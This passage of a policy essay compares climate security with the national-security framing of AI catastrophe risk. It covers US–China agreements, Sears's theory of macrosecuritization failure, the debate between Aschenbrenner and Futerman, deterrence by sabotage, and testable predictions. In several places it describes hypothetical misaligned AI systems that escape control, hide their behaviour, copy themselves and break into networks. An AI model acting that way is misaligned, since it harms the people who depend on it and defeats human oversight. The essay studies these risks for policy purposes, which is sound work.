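Neither government said in those sentences what counts as an incident. If an American model broke out of a test and damaged a Chinese hospital's computers, a call to Beijing might stop officials there from treating the damage as an attack. The two governments could just as well use the channel to complain about hackers who use AI on a government's orders. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in the same talks the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This suggests that they had conflict between themselves in mind as much as runaway systems.

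Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that both leaders wanted people always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

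### What each measure was aimed at

The measures mainly targeted a rival state, criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, thieves who copy models, and misaligned systems that act against their developers' wishes. Some targeted more than one of these.

| Date | Measure | Main target | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | American controls on chip exports | Rival state | Law |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Misuse, misaligned systems | Legal duty to report, until January 2025 |
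| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Misuse, misaligned systems | Statement |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute in Britain | Misuse, with research on misaligned systems | Voluntary testing |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Misuse, rival state | Voluntary testing |
| June 2026 | Trump's executive order | Misuse, theft | Voluntary review |
| September 2026 | Accusation of copying | Theft, rival state | Public warning |
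| September 2026 | American–Chinese incident channel | Unclear | Agreement between governments |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Misaligned systems, misuse | Voluntary |
| November 2026 | American–Chinese understanding on military AI | Military decisions made without people | Spoken only |

The only item in the table that still legally binds companies is aimed at a rival state. Binding rules are easier to write for chips than for misaligned systems, because customs officers can stop a chip at a port and a law can describe it by its speed. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model will misbehave outside the laboratory. The lack of a binding rule on misaligned systems therefore doesn't necessarily mean that officials do not care about them.

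Some governments have regulated serious AI risks without relying on security arguments. The European Union's AI Act is an ordinary law on product safety and rights. Since August 2025, it has required the companies that make the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice that explains how to comply lists loss of control as one of them. In September 2025, California's legislature passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

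### Does the security label weaken safety?

A security measure aimed at one threat can also reduce another. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government making AI companies protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained system, so that China cannot copy them. The same protections keep the weights from criminals. They also note that the United States gave up its biological weapons partly to stop the technology from spreading to its enemies, and that an international ban followed. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the ban in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. They also accept that fear of a rival can lead governments to spend more on the AI race and act less cautiously, and in an extreme case might tempt one to attack another country's data centres.

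In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) say the security argument is already doing damage. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They compare AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit on risk of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly what people accept in daily life. Starr made his proposal during the arms race with the Soviet Union, and he held that experts should measure risks while elected governments decide how much is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use a supposed race with China, and talk of extinction, to set their own limits. They say the companies also loosen the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case", which should mean a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The military, they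 argue, then adopts systems that would fail its older standards and make American forces easier to attack.

Khlaaf and Myers West give stronger evidence that AI companies have changed the vocabulary than that the military has approved any particular dangerous weapon. Later events made their worry more concrete. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Earlier that year it had pressed Anthropic to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The Pentagon thus used a security power to punish a company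 for keeping a safeguard. However, the safeguard limited what people could do with the system and had little to do with whether the system would obey them.

Supporters of a role for security agencies reply that these agencies know things nobody else does. Only people with access to nuclear secrets can judge whether a chatbot's answer about bomb design is dangerous, and the American nuclear weapons agency has helped Anthropic build a filter for such questions. Security agencies can also get access to models before release and act on intelligence they could never show to a civilian regulator. Their skills are relevant to misaligned systems too, because an AI agent that breaks into another organisation's computers leaves many of the same traces as a human hacker, and the people who defend government networks already know how to look for them.

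They know less about why the agent did it. To find out, someone has to study how developers trained the system and what happens inside it, and most people with the skills to do that are at the companies or at universities. The British institute has hired some of them, which is a good reason to think that a security body can work on loss of control if ministers let it. The American review of new models is voluntary, and nothing published about it so far requires a company to hold back a model that fails.

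## What the climate record predicts for AI catastrophe

The closest equivalent in AI policy to a limit on emissions would be a rule requiring companies to hold back any model that failed its safety tests. The climate record offers some evidence on whether security language makes such a rule more likely. In the climate cases, security officials mostly kept to their existing work, and only Europe's energy ministers, whose work included fuel, cut emissions noticeably on security grounds. The officials who now handle AI are used to dealing with spies, hackers, weapons and rival states, so they will probably do a good deal about those and much less about the continued development of systems that nobody can reliably control.

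That conclusion holds only if the AI measures really correspond to the climate ones.

### Matching the parts

| Climate change | AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Continued development of systems nobody can reliably control | Every tonne of carbon dioxide does some harm, but many AI systems may do none |
| Military adaptation | Cyber defence | Sea walls do not reduce emissions, but cyber defence might contain a runaway system |
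| Military adaptation | Military AI | Sea walls add very little to warming, but arming an unreliable system adds to the danger |
| Border control | Export controls on chips | Fences leave emissions alone, but chip controls can slow development in the country they target |
| Arctic rivalry | Competition for chips and energy | Warming opens up the Arctic's prizes, but the prize in AI is the dangerous technology itself |

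The match between emissions and AI development is the loosest. Climate scientists estimate that every thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, but nobody can give a similar figure for the risk added by training one more AI model. Building AI systems also teaches researchers how to control them, whereas burning coal does nothing to cool the planet. AI policy therefore has two counterparts to mitigation, because governments can either slow the development of the most capable systems or pay for research that makes them controllable.

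The most worrying implication of the Arctic comparison is that redirecting attention from the hazard to a rival would do more damage in AI than it has done in climate policy. Russia's bases and America's icebreakers did little to melt the ice, so at worst they drew some official attention away from the climate. Two governments that race each other for chips and power stations speed up AI development, which might harm them both.

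Europe's response to the loss of Russian gas suggests a more hopeful possibility. Fear of Russia cut emissions because much of the secure energy available to Europeans was low-carbon. By the same logic, fear of China would make AI safer wherever the best way to stay ahead is also a safe one. Protecting models from theft and building military systems that reliably do what their commanders order are safe ways to stay ahead, but rushing to train larger models is not.

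### Why great powers fail to act

The main theory behind the prediction comes from Nathan Sears, the Canadian political scientist who proposed "existential security". In his University of Toronto doctoral dissertation, he asked why states so rarely take extraordinary measures against threats to all of humanity. He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of such a threat and offers a way to survive it, but states do too little to reduce the danger.

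No world authority can act for humanity, so the great powers have to. Sears found two competing accounts of the danger within them. In one, humanity is at risk and states must restrain themselves together. In the other, the nation is at risk from rivals who may get the dangerous technology first. When the national account wins, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology. Three variables help to decide the outcome:

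- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- how much influence the people making each case have over their government, and what interests they have;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

Sears studied three cases in depth, which were the 1942–1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He counted the convention as a success and the other two as failures. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and would not give them up until a system of control was working, while the Soviet Union would not stop its own programme until the Americans had disarmed. By the late 1960s both countries had large nuclear arsenals, so they lost much less by giving up biological weapons.

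He looked briefly at seven more cases. Great powers responded at least partly to the ozone hole, nuclear proliferation and the prospect of nuclear winter, but not to calls for a ban on nuclear weapons, to the loss of species, or to climate change, which he counted twice, as global warming and as the "climate emergency".

This pattern fits the theory, but how much states had to give up could explain much of it too. Only a few chemical companies made most of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and they expected to have substitutes soon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. States may have acted on appeals on behalf of humanity mainly when doing so required little sacrifice. If so, AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to ozone-depleting gases, because limiting it would require states to give up more.

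Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questions two of the classifications. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty on an enormous scale, so it is odd to count the treaty as a success. Belfield also considers the control of anti-ballistic missiles an excellent example of cooperation between great powers. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit these defences because each feared that the other's would weaken its own deterrent. Both sides were reasoning about national security, and this led to mutual restraint, so the two accounts do not always conflict.

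Sears died in March 2023, two and a half months before scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction, so his AI case leaves out the period in which governments first took the warning seriously. The balance of power between the United States and China is unsettled enough to meet his theory's condition for failure. The other two variables are harder to judge. The companies that would gain most from a race have also warned publicly that it could kill everyone, and Trump and Xi have both said that people should stay in charge of military decisions.

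### Aschenbrenner's case for winning first

The best-known argument for the national account is *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares this advantage to that of the American-led forces in the 1991 Gulf War, who had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could matter as much, and might let whoever held it find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

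Aschenbrenner also takes loss of control seriously, and his answer depends largely on the size of the lead. He argues that a country two years ahead could pause for six months at a critical moment, or give much of its computing power to research on keeping AI under control, but that with only a two-month lead it would be too frightened of its rival to pause.

Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that the arms control agreements of the 1980s left each side in the Cold War with thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. If both had cut their warheads to zero, a small secret programme could have given one of them enormous power. He thinks AI resembles the second situation, because a few months' lead could be decisive. He also asks, "How have those climate treaties gone?" and says that climate change looks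 like a much easier problem.

The climate treaties have done better than this implies, since projected warming has fallen by roughly a degree since the Paris Agreement of 2015. They also need nearly two hundred governments to take part, while a useful AI treaty could begin with two. But Aschenbrenner is right that AI is harder in one respect, because a country that breaks an AI treaty might gain military dominance, rather than the slightly cheaper energy it would get from breaking a climate promise.

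His argument against treaties also assumes that a cheat could hide. By his own estimate, the largest training cluster would cost a trillion dollars and need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity generation. Satellites would find a site like that. But if better methods let developers reach the same result with far less computing power, hiding becomes easier and his objection becomes stronger.

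### Futerman's objection and the replies

The following month, Gideon Futerman, who studies existential risk, used Sears's theory to respond to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", only one clearly meant a danger from AI to humanity, while three described a race with China. Aschenbrenner had presented the race as a forecast, but Futerman thought the essays would help bring it about.

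Futerman's most important objection is to the pause in Aschenbrenner's plan. Officials who believe that falling behind means ruin would have to slow down on purpose while their rival catches up. History gives little reason to expect this. The Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, carried on after Germany's had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, asks what the winner would do next, since its rival would be only a year or two behind. Aschenbrenner's answer is that once America was clearly winning, it would offer China a deal that included a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. China would have to trust that promise when it was least able to enforce it.

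Several readers disputed Futerman's reasoning. One objected that he was trying to prove a fact by definition, because Sears defines macrosecuritization failure partly as a failure to remove the danger. Futerman admitted he had worded the point badly. The theory's factual claim is that national framing causes the failure, and a definition cannot establish that. Another reader doubted that rhetoric decides the matter, since AI has obvious military and economic uses however people describe it.

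A third reader pointed to a disagreement about how long it would take to solve misalignment. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could do it in months if they had a sufficient lead, which would make a short pause very useful. If the problem takes decades, or has no clean solution, a two-year lead does not help much.

One reader came to agree with Aschenbrenner because Republicans seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause and might listen only to national security officials. Events have partly supported this view. Trump's administration, which had dropped the word "safety" from its AI institute's name, later sponsored the White House Accord. But the Accord followed a series of break-ins by AI systems, and those accidents may have been more persuasive than the security argument. If an appeal on behalf of humanity failed, Futerman preferred technical standards, safety tests and ordinary legal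 duties. The EU and California have since adopted such duties.

Futerman later also argued in his opponents' terms, making a case that a government could accept even if it cared only about its own country. With Corin Katzke, he wrote *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which notes that the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for only four years, and that the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before. *The Manhattan Trap* describes three dangers that the winner of a race would have to overcome: war with its rival, loss of control of the technology, and the overthrow of democracy at home by whoever commanded it. The proposed alternative is an international system to verify that nobody is building superintelligence.

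### Can rivalry act as a brake?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a national security strategy that lists loss of control among its main threats, alongside competition between states and terrorism. Its central idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power would sabotage any rival that came close to dominance, for example with cyberattacks on its data centres. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lays out the reasoning, China would act to avoid losing its power and the United States would back down before risking a world war, so neither would build superintelligence alone. Both could then improve their AI slowly, each restrained by the other's threats.

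This would be a security argument for restraint, like the one for limiting missile defences. But it works only if each side can see what the other is building and tell an ordinary project from a bid for dominance. A mistake could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

Distrust makes it harder to negotiate a slowdown in AI development. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, claims that China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. It cites Soviet behaviour in the Cold War as a precedent. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, gives the comparison some support. But that treaty had no inspections, so the case is better evidence about unverified promises than about treaties in general.

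Security language can also make regulation look like the danger. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), officials who treat AI leadership as a condition of national survival create an almost irresistible case against regulating AI, and companies used similar language when advising the White House on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security. McLaren and Corry found regulation portrayed as a danger in climate politics too.

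A national framing does not always have this effect. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the EU and China, reports that Chinese officials treat the dangers of AI as problems for social stability and national development, and respond with extensive state regulation. Much of that regulation protects the Communist Party's control over information, so it may not be good evidence of concern about runaway systems.

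### The lesson of the atomic bomb

Sears explained why states fail to stop a dangerous technology at the start. Matthew Rendall, in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), asks why they struggle to give it up later. When scientists invented the atomic bomb, many called for international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built alliances, armies and careers around nuclear weapons. Social scientists call this the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people know too little about its effects to control it, and by the time they know enough, control has become difficult.

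Rendall adds that nuclear weapons probably make major wars rarer but much worse. Each generation of leaders gets most of the benefit and passes most of the risk on to later ones. Suppose a technology has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 8 percent, which may look acceptable, but over 35 years the risk is about 50 percent. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think they have a fair chance of dying in a nuclear war but do not name it among their country's biggest problems.

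Whether AI fits depends on what kind of risk it is. Many people who worry about superintelligence imagine a single dangerous transition, after which humanity is either safe or finished. Rendall suspects that keeping AI under control may be a long effort with no clear end, more like curing all diseases than curing polio. In that case, companies and governments could always find a reason to take one more step in developing AI. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, and the top one explodes.

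Uchaev and Kvartalnov's *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* finds a similar habit in the atomic debates of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. They argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" threats to humanity, in effect treating them as lasting conditions. The climate convention remained in place after that period, but policymakers also kept planning around rising temperatures.

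*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) recommends rebuilding relations between the great powers before expecting them to disarm. For AI, this would make regular talks between Washington and Beijing valuable even if they produced no limits for years.

### Speaking for humanity

Sears and Futerman hoped that governments would come to treat AI as a danger to humanity. Others doubt this would be safe. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would get to define humanity and its interests. Powerful states have often justified violence in the name of civilisation, and a security policy for the whole species might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Sears shared some of this worry, and Belfield quotes him asking who defines humanity "and for what ends".

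Aschenbrenner's plan is an example of what they mean. He wants the United States to lead, enforce safety rules on other countries and use superintelligence to stop hostile states from building their own. He describes this as a duty to the free world and "all of humanity". India had objected to the Security Council's climate resolution for reasons similar to theirs.

Hobson and Corry also fear that governments that treat risks like threats will take emergency measures with no obvious limit, because a risk, unlike an enemy, is never defeated. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which he considers worldwide surveillance as a defence against future technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation.

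How far this applies to AI depends on how many people can build dangerous systems. If building one takes a huge data centre, inspectors could visit a few dozen sites and leave everyone else alone. If a laptop is enough, enforcing a ban would require surveillance much closer to the kind Hobson and Corry fear. This is a reason to act while there are still few builders. It is still unclear who should appoint the inspectors, and the General Assembly, where Vanuatu won its climate case, has no power to send any.

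### Where AI differs from the climate

Advanced AI should be much easier to control directly than emissions, because only a few companies build the most capable AI, while almost everyone causes some emissions. Futerman points out that a moratorium on advanced AI would affect far fewer people than deep cuts in emissions, and that companies which have publicly warned of extinction will find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies did. But a government can also recruit a few companies into a race more easily, and distillation may help others catch up.

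The speed of AI could both help and hinder efforts to prevent a catastrophe. An article in Resources, the magazine of an American institute for environmental economics, calls AI "climate change on steroids", because both risks are global and possibly irreversible but AI might cause a catastrophe within years. Emission cuts are unpopular partly because they bring results so slowly, and a politician who prevented an AI disaster might live to see the benefit. Adaptation is also a poor substitute for prevention if nobody can correct or stop the system afterwards. But a fast crisis leaves little time to negotiate. Futerman notes that diplomats drafted and debated the American plan for atomic control in about a year without agreeing on it.

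Deudney's objection that nobody intends pollution applies less to a misaligned AI. A system that hides its behaviour, copies itself and breaks into networks would act much like an enemy, so security agencies' skills suit this problem better than they suit climate change. The resemblance could also mislead the agencies. An intelligence officer who finds an intruder in a government network will probably suspect China first, and might blame a foreign state for an accident at an American company.

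A misaligned system would also endanger its owner first, which weakens the free-rider problem. Suppose two rival governments are each developing a system with an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control and ruining both countries. If both go ahead, the chance of ruin is 19 percent. If one stops, it falls to 10 percent. Either government could therefore remove almost half the risk by itself, whereas a country that causes a fiftieth of the world's emissions can remove only a fiftieth of the climate problem.

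It would also give its rival the lead. A government will stop only if it fears those nine percentage points of risk more than coming second. If its leaders put the chance of escape at 1 percent instead of 10, stopping alone would reduce the risk by only about one point. Leaders' beliefs, the third of Sears's variables, therefore matter much more for AI than for climate change, where even a convinced government gains little by acting alone.

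The strongest reason to doubt that countries will restrain AI is that it promises military power. No country gains a weapon by emitting carbon dioxide, so the Pentagon had no reason to want more emissions for their own sake. Defence ministries do want more capable AI. Their involvement in climate policy mostly failed to reduce the danger, but their involvement in AI could increase it.

### Four questions for a government AI project

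The four questions applied here to climate policies can also be applied to a proposal, although the answers are forecasts. Aschenbrenner describes his proposal in *IV. The Project*, which predicts that the American government will take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. The idea spread quickly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recounts that a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI. By December 2026 the leading companies were still separate competitors, so his forecast has not come true, but it still could.

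The project would mainly protect the United States and its democratic allies against China. Aschenbrenner also wants to protect people from rogue AI, but he thinks that requires an American lead.

The defence and intelligence agencies would be in charge. He expects the companies to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He proposes that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, an improvement on the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president knew nothing about.

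Most of the money, which Aschenbrenner puts in the trillions, would buy chips and power stations. The project would also pay for new weapons and defences, protection against spies, and research on controlling AI, though that research would compete with everything else. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features, so a government that wanted a safer project could start with those.

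Finally, Aschenbrenner makes a reasonable case that the project would reduce the danger compared with competition between private companies, which is what would otherwise happen. Commercial rivals may all rush because any that waited would fall behind, whereas a merged project could stop without losing customers to a competitor. It would also be harder to steal from.

But the extra money would also bring superintelligence sooner. If the project saved two years and then spent six months of its lead on safety, researchers would have 18 months less to learn how to control such systems. Aschenbrenner could reply that useful research is possible only with very advanced systems, so six months at the end are worth more than two years earlier on. Nobody knows whether he is right. China would also probably notice a trillion-dollar programme and start its own, which would shrink the lead that was supposed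 to make the pause possible.

The climate record suggests that officials would go ahead on schedule with the parts of the project closest to ordinary defence work, such as secrecy, construction and weapons, but would postpone the pause. It also suggests that they might not postpone it if the project's own systems did serious damage on American networks, because its managers would then have an immediate reason to stop that did not depend on concern for humanity.

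### Predictions that could fail

1. Governments will spend far more on cyber defence, military AI and export enforcement than on keeping AI systems under control. If the American or British budget for 2028 gives research on control even a tenth of what it gives the other three together, this prediction is wrong.

2. When the United States makes binding AI rules on national security grounds, they will mostly concern who can obtain American chips and models. A federal rule in force before the end of 2028 that makes an American company withhold a model because it failed a test of control would refute this.

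3. Through 2028, the United States and China will find it easier to agree on reporting incidents and on keeping people in charge of weapons than on limiting development. A published agreement that caps the power of new AI systems, and lets each country check the other, would show that rivalry is a weaker obstacle than Sears thought.

4. Safety measures that rest only on a president's authority will not last much longer than the presidency, as happened to the Pentagon's climate plans. The next president takes office in January 2029. The prediction fails if Congress writes the outside audits in the White House Accord into law by then, or if a president from the other party keeps them in force through 2029.

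5. Armed forces will take more care to control their own AI than they took to cut their own emissions, because a system that disobeys orders harms them first. If an official audit finds by the end of 2028 that the Pentagon knowingly put systems into service after they had failed its own tests of control, then the danger to the owner is a much weaker safeguard than it appears.
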